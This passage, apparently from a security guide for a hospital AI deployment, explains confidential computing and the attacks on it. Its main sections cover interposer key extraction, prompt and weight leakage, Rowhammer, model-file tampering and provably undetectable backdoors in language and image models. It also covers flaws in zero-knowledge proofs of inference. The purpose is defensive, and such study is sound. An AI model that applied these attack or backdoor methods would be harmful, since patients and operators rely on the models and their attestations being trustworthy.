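The assistant's software can hide a "no result" reply, the decrypted scores and the order-signing key from the cloud company only if the company cannot read or change that software. In the hospital example, a confidential virtual machine and a GPU with a matching protected mode are supposed to prevent the company from doing either. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that such hardware separates the party that runs the chip (here the cloud company) from the party that secures it (a processor maker such as Intel) and the party that controls the data (the hospitals).

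### Four links from the chip to the keys

Four things have to happen before the assistant can sign its first order.

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects only a selected part of a program, called an enclave. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can extend the protected area to its own memory and computation, according to Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents.
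2. The machine measures its software by hashing each stage before running it. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security engineering, gives the usual rule: the new value is a hash of the old value joined to the next measurement. Changing one file therefore changes every later value.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurements and the version of its firmware. The GPU signs a statement of its own.
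4. A key broker, which is a separate program, compares the statements with a list of approved values. If they match, it releases the order-signing key to the virtual machine.

| Link | What it should establish | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption | The host's software cannot read the assistant's data | The chip's design, and that nobody is tapping the memory wires |
| Measurement | Which software started | Whoever decided that this software was safe |
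| Signed attestation | A genuine chip made the statement | That no attestation key has ever left a chip |
| Key release | Only approved software gets the keys | The broker, its list and whoever runs it |

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it behaves well. An assistant's hash is the same whether it obeys or ignores an instruction hidden in a referral letter. Whoever checks the measurement also has to know the correct hash, and Unmitigated Risk cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders called checking attestation their main difficulty with this technology. Apple publishes every production build of its private cloud software in a public log, so a user's device can refuse a server whose measurement isn't there. The hospitals could do the same on a small scale if two of them built the assistant's software independently and compared the hashes.

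The hospitals should also run the key broker themselves or hire an independent one. If the cloud company both hosts the machine and checks its attestation, the hospitals are again relying on the company's word.

### Reading an attestation key off the memory wires

The first and third links failed together in October 2025, when Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers without breaking the cipher. Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which mixes the memory address into the encryption but nothing that changes over time, so writing the same value to the same address again sends the same ciphertext across the wires. An eavesdropper who knows some of the values can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. SGX on desktop chips had avoided this weakness, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and the chipmakers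 wanted to support a terabyte.

The eavesdropping device is an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and copies the signals to a recorder. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. It could capture only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the processor's caches so that the data had to travel over the wires. The attacker therefore needs both physical access and control of the host's software, which a data centre's operator has.

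The target was the key with which an Intel enclave vouches for the machine's other attestation keys.

1. To sign a message, the enclave picks a secret random number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, the software first fills a table with multiples of the point, then looks up a few bits of k at a time. With four bits per lookup, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups.
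2. The table's contents are public, so the attacker can match each entry to its ciphertext.
3. The attacker watches each lookup and finds the result in the dictionary, which reveals those bits of k.
4. The private key follows from k and the finished signature.

An attacker who learns k, the secret number used to make a signature, can compute the private key from that one signature. The signature contains two numbers, r and s, where s = (h + rd)/k, h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. For example, take arithmetic modulo 101, with h = 20, r = 37, d = 5 and k = 2. Then h + rd = 205, which is 3 modulo 101, and s = 52, because 2·52 = 104 is also 3 modulo 101. The attacker computes sk − h = 104 − 20 = 84 and divides by 37, which means multiplying by 71 because 37·71 is 1 modulo 101. The result is 5, the private key.

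Constant-time code does not prevent this. It takes the same steps in the same order whatever the secret is, but the values still differ, and the encryption shows when one repeats. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying they extracted signing keys from constant-time code on an AMD machine with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory.

With the Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any statement they liked, on any computer. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own. In one demonstration, a front end for a language model passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks while running without any protection. A hospital that accepts statements from every genuine Intel server therefore depends on the physical security of all of them, including those the cloud company has never owned.

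### The two earlier attacks

Two other interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public a few weeks earlier, both on Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory. Intel credits WireTap largely to the same researchers as TEE.fail, and Battering RAM to a separate group from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

| Attack | What the device does | Memory | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
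| WireTap | Listens, and builds a dictionary of ciphertexts | DDR4 | Extracted SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Alters addresses, so that two of them lead to the same memory cell | DDR4 | Read and wrote SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Listens, and builds a dictionary of ciphertexts | DDR5 | Extracted keys from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP machines |

Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks that alter memory, like Battering RAM, because the processor can then check whether memory has changed. This mode doesn't stop a device that only reads memory traffic. Newer memory didn't stop such devices either. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the platforms to which the researchers extended WireTap.

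### Whether a physical attack counts as a failure

Intel regards all three attacks as outside the scope of its memory encryption. It cites a 2021 publication, which stated that this encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against someone with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips, so a software update couldn't help much.

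Chuang and colleagues object that many customers buy the hardware for protection from the person who has physical access to it, though they don't dispute what the makers wrote. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust whoever runs a machine. In many such networks, anyone can join from any location by presenting a valid attestation. An operator who can forge an attestation can read secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

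The makers' position is consistent, and they stated it before the attacks. But Intel (2025) also defines TDX as protecting a virtual machine from the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines), the host operating system and the "cloud administrator". A hospital manager could easily assume that "cloud administrator" includes one with a key to the server room. According to Unmitigated Risk, the confusion arose because Intel designed SGX for copy protection on desktop computers and cloud providers later adopted it for a different purpose.

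TEE.fail requires an attacker to open a server, install a board and alter the operating system, which one dishonest technician would find hard to do unnoticed in a guarded data centre. But the guards work for the company, so they offer no protection if the company itself decides to look at the data. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

### Prompts that leak to the host's software

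A host can also learn prompts without tampering with the hardware. Before a language model processes text, its software looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a number. This normally happens on the CPU, even if the model runs on a protected GPU. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used these lookups to read prompts from a TDX machine while its memory remained encrypted.

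1. The table sorts tokens into numbered buckets. In their example, software looking for "Hello" goes to the right bucket, checks the first entry, which is "PAINT", moves on to "Hello" and stops.
2. TDX lets the host block pages of the virtual machine's memory for a while, which is useful for moving the machine to another server. A malicious host blocks the pages that hold the table. Each lookup then causes a fault that reveals which page the software wanted.
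3. The host times its own memory accesses to find out which 64-byte piece of the page is in the cache.
4. The last entry in each search is usually a token from the prompt. A second language model removes the leftovers from failed searches.

After seeing each question once, the attack perfectly recovered 287 of 500 one-sentence questions from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Gemma 3. In a test on 500 invented personal profiles, it recovered the US Social Security number in 90.8% of cases from Llama and 99.8% from Gemma. The Llama lookups took 62 milliseconds per prompt under observation, which a doctor would not notice.

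The attacker first has to locate the table, which took about six hours and would need some 4,000 prompts of the attacker's choosing, so the cloud company would need an accomplice with a login. The locations stay valid until the software restarts. A nightly restart would force the attacker to begin again, but Hornetz and colleagues call their method unoptimised, so this would do little more than delay the attack. Their test machine had a single processor core. A busy server that handles several prompts at once would probably produce a trace that is harder to interpret.

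Replies need protection as well. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how a program with few privileges can use traces in the cache to reconstruct the output of a model on the same computer. Those attacks targeted ordinary local installations, but Hornetz and colleagues say theirs could also extend to replies.

Intel says that software inside the protected machine can prevent the leaks described in *TDXRay* (2026) by following the company's guidance. AMD classes the paper's techniques as known, documented and out of scope. In practice, this leaves the problem to the developers of the assistant's software.

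That programmer can defend against the attack with an oblivious map, a table whose memory access pattern looks the same whichever token the software looks up. Hornetz and colleagues found that this made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. At ten microseconds per token, a referral letter of 1,000 tokens would take an extra hundredth of a second. *OTRO* (2026) takes the same approach with a different kind of oblivious memory. A monitor inside the virtual machine could also detect the attack by counting page faults, which rise sharply while it runs.

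### Weights that leak through repeated ciphertexts

The repetition that exposed Intel's key can also expose a model. In Yuan, Liu and colleagues' *HyperTheft* (2024), the attacker sees only patterns in the encrypted memory of a protected neural network and uses them to generate substitute weights. The substitute weights reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. The attacker did not need to know the network's structure or have any valid inputs for it. *CipherSteal* (2025) applies a similar idea to the inputs, which in the hospital example would be patients' records.

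The attacker in these two cases has to see the ciphertext, and the choice of hardware affects who can. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Ciphertext Hiding conceals it from the host's software. On TDX machines, the host receives only zeros when it tries to read protected memory, so an attacker needs an interposer. The hospitals should therefore require one of these rather than older AMD servers, where an intruder in the host's software might be able to read the ciphertext remotely.

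Memory accesses can leak weights even if the attacker can't see the ciphertext. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights and biases from an SGX enclave by observing which memory the activation function's code accesses. If the code takes one path for small inputs and another for large ones, an attacker who chooses the inputs can search for the point where the path changes. Model extraction uses a similar search for switching points, but here the attacker doesn't need to see the scores.

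### Models with only part of the work inside

Some systems keep only a small part of the computation in a hardware enclave. They suit a vendor who wants to install a secret model on a customer's computer when its GPU has no protected mode. The enclave hides a number by adding noise, sends it to the GPU for multiplication, and removes the effect of the noise from the answer. For example, to multiply 4 by a weight of 6, the enclave adds noise of 10 and sends 14. The GPU returns 84, and the enclave subtracts 10·6 = 60 to get 24.

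But computing the 60 takes as much work as the multiplication that the enclave was meant to avoid. Doing this for a layer of a language model, rather than a single weight, is far too slow. Designers therefore compute the effects of a few noise vectors once, when the system starts, and later produce "new" noise by mixing those vectors in random proportions.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke two kinds of system that take this shortcut. One kind hides test inputs in the GPU's work to catch cheating. Suppose the enclave stores a single test vector, (1, 2, 3), and multiplies it by a fresh random number each time. The GPU's operator sees (5, 0, 7) and (20, 40, 60) in one batch, then (31, 62, 93) and (3, 9, 4) in the next. Only (20, 40, 60) and (31, 62, 93) are multiples of the same vector, so these are the tests.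 The operator can then answer every multiple of (1, 2, 3) correctly and falsify any other result. Soter, a published system, mixes ten stored vectors, so its tests fill a ten-dimensional space instead of a line. The operator can still find that space by comparing batches.

The other kind of system shuffles the model's weights and keeps the correct order secret. The enclave reorders its data to match, and the noise hides that reordering. An attacker who knows which small space the noise comes from can solve for the order algebraically. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours.

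Better hardware would not have prevented either attack, because both work even when the enclave is perfect. Fresh noise for every query would have prevented them, but it adds the overhead that the designers were trying to avoid. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports a separate weakness shared by existing lightweight methods of disguising weights. A vendor considering partial shielding should probably choose a GPU with a protected mode instead, like the one the hospitals' assistant already runs on.

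### Flipped bits in GPU memory

An attacker who cannot read a model may still be able to damage it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping the first exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes the exponent bits from 01110 to 11110 and the weight to 32,768.

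GPUHammer, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2025, was the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. On an A6000 card, a single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to below 1%. The attacking program has to run on the same GPU as the victim. An attacker who knows the model's weights can more easily choose a damaging bit, and Yuan and colleagues note that the weights they recover make severe bit-flip attacks possible.

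Attestation does not detect bits flipped in memory later, since the signed statement describes the software as it was at the start. The classifier is at greater risk than the assistant because the cloud server runs it outside any protected hardware. The hospitals should require error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, and GPUs that no other customer shares. Their daily test scans would expose a collapse in accuracy but could miss a flip that affects only a few unusual scans, so the server should also compare the weights in memory with the signed file every few hours.

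### What a confidential GPU costs

Published measurements differ, partly because the baselines and workloads do.

| Test | Throughput lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 on a processor with TDX or SGX (Chrapek and colleagues) | Under 10% | Under 20% per token |
| Language models on an H100 (Chrapek and colleagues) | 4% to 8% | Not in the summary figures |
| Mistral-7B on an H100 with TDX (Wang and colleagues) | 15.0% | 21.8% to the first token |
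| Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100 with TDX (Wang and colleagues) | 17.5% | 27.8% to the first token |

The lower GPU figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), which found that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the lower, confidential speed. The table gives losses as percentages of the unprotected speed, as is usual.

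Averages understate the slowdown near full load. In Wang and colleagues' test, with 32 requests in progress, the larger model took 20.8 seconds to produce a first token in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because the protected system had already reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second. That is about 3,000 an hour, so twelve hospitals could probably share one GPU. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity.

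These overheads are tiny compared with the overhead of computing on encrypted data, which Forough and colleagues say takes 100 to 10,000 times the resources of unprotected computation. For a language model of useful size, the hospitals can realistically choose only between confidential hardware and trusting whoever runs the machine.

### Whom the hospitals fear

The team can settle most of the dispute over scope for its own case by going through the people who might attack the assistant.

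| Feared party | Does the hardware protect the assistant? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer of the cloud company | Mostly | A server and GPU that nobody else uses |
| An intruder in the host's software | Yes for stored data, no for prompts | An oblivious map; a count of page faults |
| Someone with an attestation key from another server | No, if the hospitals accept any genuine processor | A list of approved processors |
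| A technician with access to the server | No | Proof of location; locked racks and an outside audit |
| The cloud company itself | No | A different operator |

Keeping a list of approved processors takes little effort and fixes the largest weakness. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel says that platform owners can identify their machines by the certificates used in attestation. A key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list would then be useless against the hospitals. The attacker would have to physically open one of the few servers that are.

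The last row is decisive here because the cloud company already holds the CKKS ciphertexts, and breaking the confidential machine could also give it the hospitals' CKKS keys. The hospitals adopted CKKS because they didn't want to trust this company, so it would make little sense to let it undo that protection with $1,000 of equipment.

They should therefore move the assistant to a second provider that never receives the CKKS ciphertexts. Running it at one of the hospitals would also work, but that hospital's technicians would then be the operators and have access to patient data from eleven other hospitals. Attestation and the list of processors are still worthwhile either way.

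If a move is impossible, the assumption list has to record that the secrecy of the scans depends on the company's physical security, and each hospital should add enough noise to its scores to protect its key even if the company sees the scores. A hospital would not notice an interposer that only listens, and the entry under "how the hospital would notice" should record this.

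## Signed model files and proofs of correct inference

The vendor's tuned classifier depends on training software, a release process, a registry that stores model files, and the code that loads the file on the cloud server. The vendor's signature protects the file between release and loading. It doesn't cover what happened before the vendor signed, or what the model does once it is loaded.

### What a model signature covers

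A model usually consists of several files, so in June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The bundle can include datasets too.
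2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature.

The format accepts company certificates, bare keys, or signatures made through Sigstore, a service that can tie a signature to a login instead of a long-lived key. In the example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the recipient has to specify the identity of the signer they expect. Otherwise an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement under their own name.

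Signing the whole bundle matters because an attacker can do damage by changing a small file, even if the weights are untouched. Suppose the vendor's settings file specifies that pixel values are divided by 255 at each hospital. If an attacker changes that number to 1, every scan enters the encrypted classifier 255 times too large, and the computation probably overflows.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the vendor's key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The model could still be inaccurate, contain a backdoor, or be an old version with a known flaw, because old signatures still verify. The hospitals should keep a list of the versions they currently accept. The cloud server should load the same copy it checked, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the load.

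### Failures on the way to the server

Many PyTorch model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to almost any Python function. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's commands before the model itself runs.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, that opened a remote connection to an attacker's machine when loaded. The hub's scanner missed them. The attackers had placed their commands at the start of a deliberately broken file, which Python executes until it reaches the error. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even with the setting meant to load only weights. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. Formats such as safetensors avoid the main danger because they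 store numbers and a description of their layout, but no instructions to execute.

In September 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a new model at the old address. Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered some models under such names, and the researchers gained access to machines that ran their replacements. A recipient who checks a recorded hash or the signer's identity would detect the replacement.

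In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, which published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Signing would not have helped users, because any signature made by that process would have been valid. In March 2026, two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to language models, collected passwords and cloud credentials from the machines that installed them. A similar package in a model vendor's training software could steal the model-signing key or alter the model before the vendor signs it.

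The hospitals should accept only model files in a format without executable instructions, and load even signed files in a process that has no network access and no keys.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A hospital that tests the signed model before using it still can't rule out a backdoor planted by whoever trained it, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

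A client may hire a trainer who returns a classifier but secretly keeps a backdoor key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the classifier labels it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

| What the tester can do | Training methods covered | Assumption |
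|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | Any | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Random Fourier features, which train a network with one hidden layer of random cosine functions | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |

The assumptions are mild by cryptographic standards. Digital signatures can be built from any one-way function, and the security of CKKS depends on the hardness of lattice problems.

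In the second case, the altered input differs from the original in about d^ε places, where d is the number of input values and ε can be any positive number. For a hospital scan with 262,144 pixels, ε = 0.25 gives about 23 changed pixels. That figure is only an illustration, because the theorem describes how the number of changes grows with d, but a radiologist would be unlikely to notice a change on that scale.

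High accuracy on 10,000 held-out scans in an acceptance test is therefore good evidence that the model is accurate on ordinary scans, but almost no evidence that it is accurate on scans prepared by someone with the key. Tests of robustness to adversarial inputs have the same limit. An honestly trained model might have no adversarial examples while a backdoored version has one near every input, and no efficient test could distinguish the two.

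The stronger guarantee, which holds against a tester who reads the weights, doesn't cover the deep networks that hospitals would use. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove it for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to networks whose weights the trainer has deliberately scrambled. The weaker guarantee, against a tester who only submits inputs, covers every kind of network. Few hospitals could find a hidden mechanism by reading millions of weights anyway.

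Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A proof that the vendor followed the agreed training procedure would help only if it also covered the random numbers, because tampering with those is enough to plant the second kind of backdoor. The hospitals could supply the random numbers, but this works only if they also specify the procedure, which may be difficult because they hired the vendor for its expertise.

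A hospital that poisons joint training has much less power than the vendor. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

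### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences reduce the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one in their 2022 paper. The user adds random noise to an input several times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the original and altered scans receive nearly the same average. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level may be able to prepare a larger alteration. The hospitals also need a separate encrypted classification for each copy.

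*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas inspired by random self-reducibility, the property that the answer to one question can be computed from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answer to x is always 6x modulo 101, and a backdoored model is right on 99% of inputs but wrong at x = 20. To find the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, say 37, and queries the model on 20 + 37 = 57 and on 37. The model returns 39 and 20, and the difference is 19, which is 6·20 modulo 101. Each query on its own is random, so both answers are correct at least 98% of the time, whichever x the attacker chose.

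This requires the true labels to have a known mathematical structure. Nobody knows of a comparable rule that relates the diagnosis of one scan to the diagnoses of two random scans.

The hospitals still hold the joint model from before the vendor's tuning, so they can also run it locally on each scan and send the scan to a radiologist if the two models strongly disagree. An alteration that activates the vendor's backdoor has no special effect on the joint model, which the vendor never touched. An attacker could look for an alteration that fools both models, but that would take ordinary evasion against the joint model, where the backdoor key doesn't help. The main drawback is the extra work for radiologists, since honest tuning also produces disagreements.

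### What a proof of inference proves

Even if the signed model is sound, a server could run a different one. A zero-knowledge proof of inference addresses this. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the server, or prover, supplies a proof that anyone can check. The statement being proved is that there are weights that match the commitment and that, in the declared architecture, produce output y on input x (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*).

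A proof of correct inference can be valid for an adversarial example. If a clinic alters a scan x by δ so that the classifier f returns "healthy", the proof correctly shows that f(x + δ) is "healthy". Answers produced by a backdoor also come with valid proofs. Signatures on images can be used to check whether the scan came unaltered from a scanner.

A proof of correct inference doesn't show that the model is as large as advertised. Gong and colleagues describe how a provider can declare a large architecture and fill it with a small model plus weights that contribute nothing. The provider then runs only the small model, and the proofs remain valid. Because the proof connects an answer to the committed weights, the vendor should compute the commitment from the tested model file and include it in the signed manifest.

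### When rounding changes the model

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, but neural networks use fractions. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which scales and rounds each number much as CKKS does.

Suppose a classifier reports a tumour when 0.30x₁ − 0.27x₂ is positive. For x₁ = 0.80 and x₂ = 0.85, the result is 0.0105, so it reports a tumour. If we convert the model to integers by multiplying each number by 16 and rounding down, 0.30 and 0.27 both become 4, and the inputs become 12 and 13. The result is then 4·12 − 4·13 = −4, so the converted model reports no tumour, and the prover can produce a valid proof of that answer.

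Real systems round far more finely, so most disagreements affect close decisions, although errors can build up in long computations. The hospitals' acceptance tests have to run on the converted model, because results from the original may not hold for it. Evasion tests also have to be repeated, because an attacker can look for inputs on which the two versions disagree.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, identifies another problem with serving the original model and proving the converted one. When the two disagree, even an honest provider can't produce a proof. Whether a proof arrives depends on hidden values inside the model, so an attacker can extract information from the failures by querying repeatedly, much as the CKKS server does from retries.

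Song's system instead records the original computation and checks random parts of it, allowing for normal rounding. At the default setting, if at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the errors is at most 2^−105. Even a provider that makes 2^64 attempts has only about a 2^−41 chance of succeeding. But a provider that falsifies slightly less than half may pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth increases the total number of samples, across three groups, from 315 to 2,073. Changing one word in a 500-word answer would still fall far below that threshold, so the method is suited to catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it can't guarantee an individual diagnosis.

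### Proof systems that accepted false statements

A proof is only as reliable as the list of equations, or constraints, that the verifier checks. If the developers leave one out, the prover can use values that the missing constraint would have ruled out.

A converted network often has to divide by its scaling factor. To divide 20 by 4, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r such that 4q + r = 20, and the verifier should also check that both are in the right range. The correct answer is q = 5 and r = 0. If arithmetic is modulo 101 and the verifier doesn't check the range of q, the prover can claim q = 30 and r = 1, because 4·30 + 1 = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The next layer then receives 30 instead of 5.

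*Lie to Me* (2026) tested four general-purpose proof toolchains by feeding them false values. It found 13 bugs. Seven of them could let a false statement pass, and several of those seven came from missing constraints. The developers fixed six of the seven.

Trying to save proving time can create such gaps. Xue and colleagues found that up to 48.7% of the constraints in their test networks were redundant, and removing them cut proving time by a third on average. But some constraints are redundant only as long as others remain. If x + y = 10, a check that x lies between 0 and 10 implies the same for y, so either range check can be removed, but not both. With neither check, a prover could use x = 50 and y = −40. Their tool guards against this kind of circular reasoning, in which each check is removed because the other implies it.

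Another set of failures involves the Fiat–Shamir transformation. In many proof protocols, the verifier sends random challenges that the prover can't predict. The transformation removes this exchange by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far. If developers leave a value v out of the hash, the prover can learn the challenge first and choose v afterwards. Suppose the challenge is 37 and the verifier checks whether 20 + 37v = 5 modulo 101. A cheating prover can solve the equation and submit v = 46. If v had been in the hash, changing it would also have changed the challenge.

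OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The flaws let the researchers prove false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. They reported the flaws between September and December 2025, and developers fixed the last one in March 2026. Most fixes took one or two lines of code. Ordinary tests had missed the flaws because such tests run an honest prover. Jolt later needed another repair because a missing equality check let a forged proof pass, as zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes. The developers fixed it quickly after a private report.

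Most of these systems prove that ordinary programs ran correctly, so the reports don't show that any particular model was affected. Because such flaws occur, a team should record the exact version of the verifier and how quickly its developers fix them.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to attack Fiat–Shamir even when developers hash everything correctly. The attack applies to proofs based on GKR, a standard protocol that checks a computation layer by layer. For any hash function, an attacker can build a program that computes the hash internally, predicts its own challenge, and uses the prediction to get a false result accepted. The attacker can even hide this in a program that behaves exactly like an honest one. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* is part of a Cryptography Engineering series that explains the result.

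The attack doesn't forge proofs for an arbitrary existing model, because the attacker has to choose how the program is written. According to Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, practical attacks are doubtful because the required programs remain highly contrived. But a dishonest vendor has a reason to write such a program. The hospitals should therefore generate the constraints themselves from a simple description of the network, using a standard compiler, rather than accept a ready-made set from the vendor.

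### What proofs cost

Published proving times are hard to compare because they differ in hardware, text length and the parts of the computation covered. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on an ordinary processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proofs of training but reports the time for a 512-token test.

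| Source of the figure | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (zkLLM) | 388 seconds |
| Gong and colleagues | 13 billion parameters (zkLLM) | Under 15 minutes |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 (zkGPT) | About 25 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
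| Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, random samples only | 450 seconds |

Verifying a proof is much faster than generating it. The proof that took 388 seconds to generate takes 2.4 seconds to verify and occupies 183 kilobytes. Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which proving takes at least 10,000 times as long as running the model. According to Song, the most efficient complete system he knows of takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to process a prompt. These ratios differ partly because they use different baselines and partly because proving methods have improved.

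*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a protocol that needs far less computation and prepares its commitment in 5.8 milliseconds. The protocol replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how well different models can be told apart by their internal values, so a team would have to test that assumption on its own model.

At 388 seconds per proof, one machine could prove about 220 answers a day. A provider could commit to every answer and prove only those that the client later selects at random. If the client selects 5% of answers and the provider falsifies 50, the client has about a 92% chance of catching at least one. That would deter a provider from routinely using a cheaper model, but a single false answer would go undetected 95% of the time.

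None of these figures applies directly to the hospitals' classifier, because the cloud server works on encrypted scans. A proof would have to cover the CKKS operations, which require far more computation than their plaintext equivalents.

Alternatively, the hospitals could send each encrypted scan to both the cloud company and the vendor, have both run the same computation, and compare the two replies bit for bit before decrypting either. CKKS computation is repeatable if both parties use the same software and draw any added noise from a shared seed. This would double the computation, but the extra work is small compared with generating a proof, and the hospital would never use its secret key on a crafted ciphertext. The hospital could also react openly to a mismatch, because the comparison doesn't involve the key. The assumption list would then have to include that the vendor and the cloud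 company don't collude.

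## Image matching and signed photographs

A model file can have a valid signature and still contain a backdoor. Two public cases involving photographs show similar failures, in which nobody broke the cryptography. In 2021, Apple proposed to search users' photos for known child abuse images, using a neural network combined with well-tested cryptography. In 2025, a Nikon camera put a valid signature on a picture that it had not taken.

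### How Apple planned to match photos without seeing them

Apple wanted to check photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as users uploaded them to iCloud Photos. Its *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes a three-part system for doing this.

1. **NeuralHash** is a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. In NeuralHash, a neural network turns the image into 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix turns those into 96. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0, which gives a 96-bit hash.
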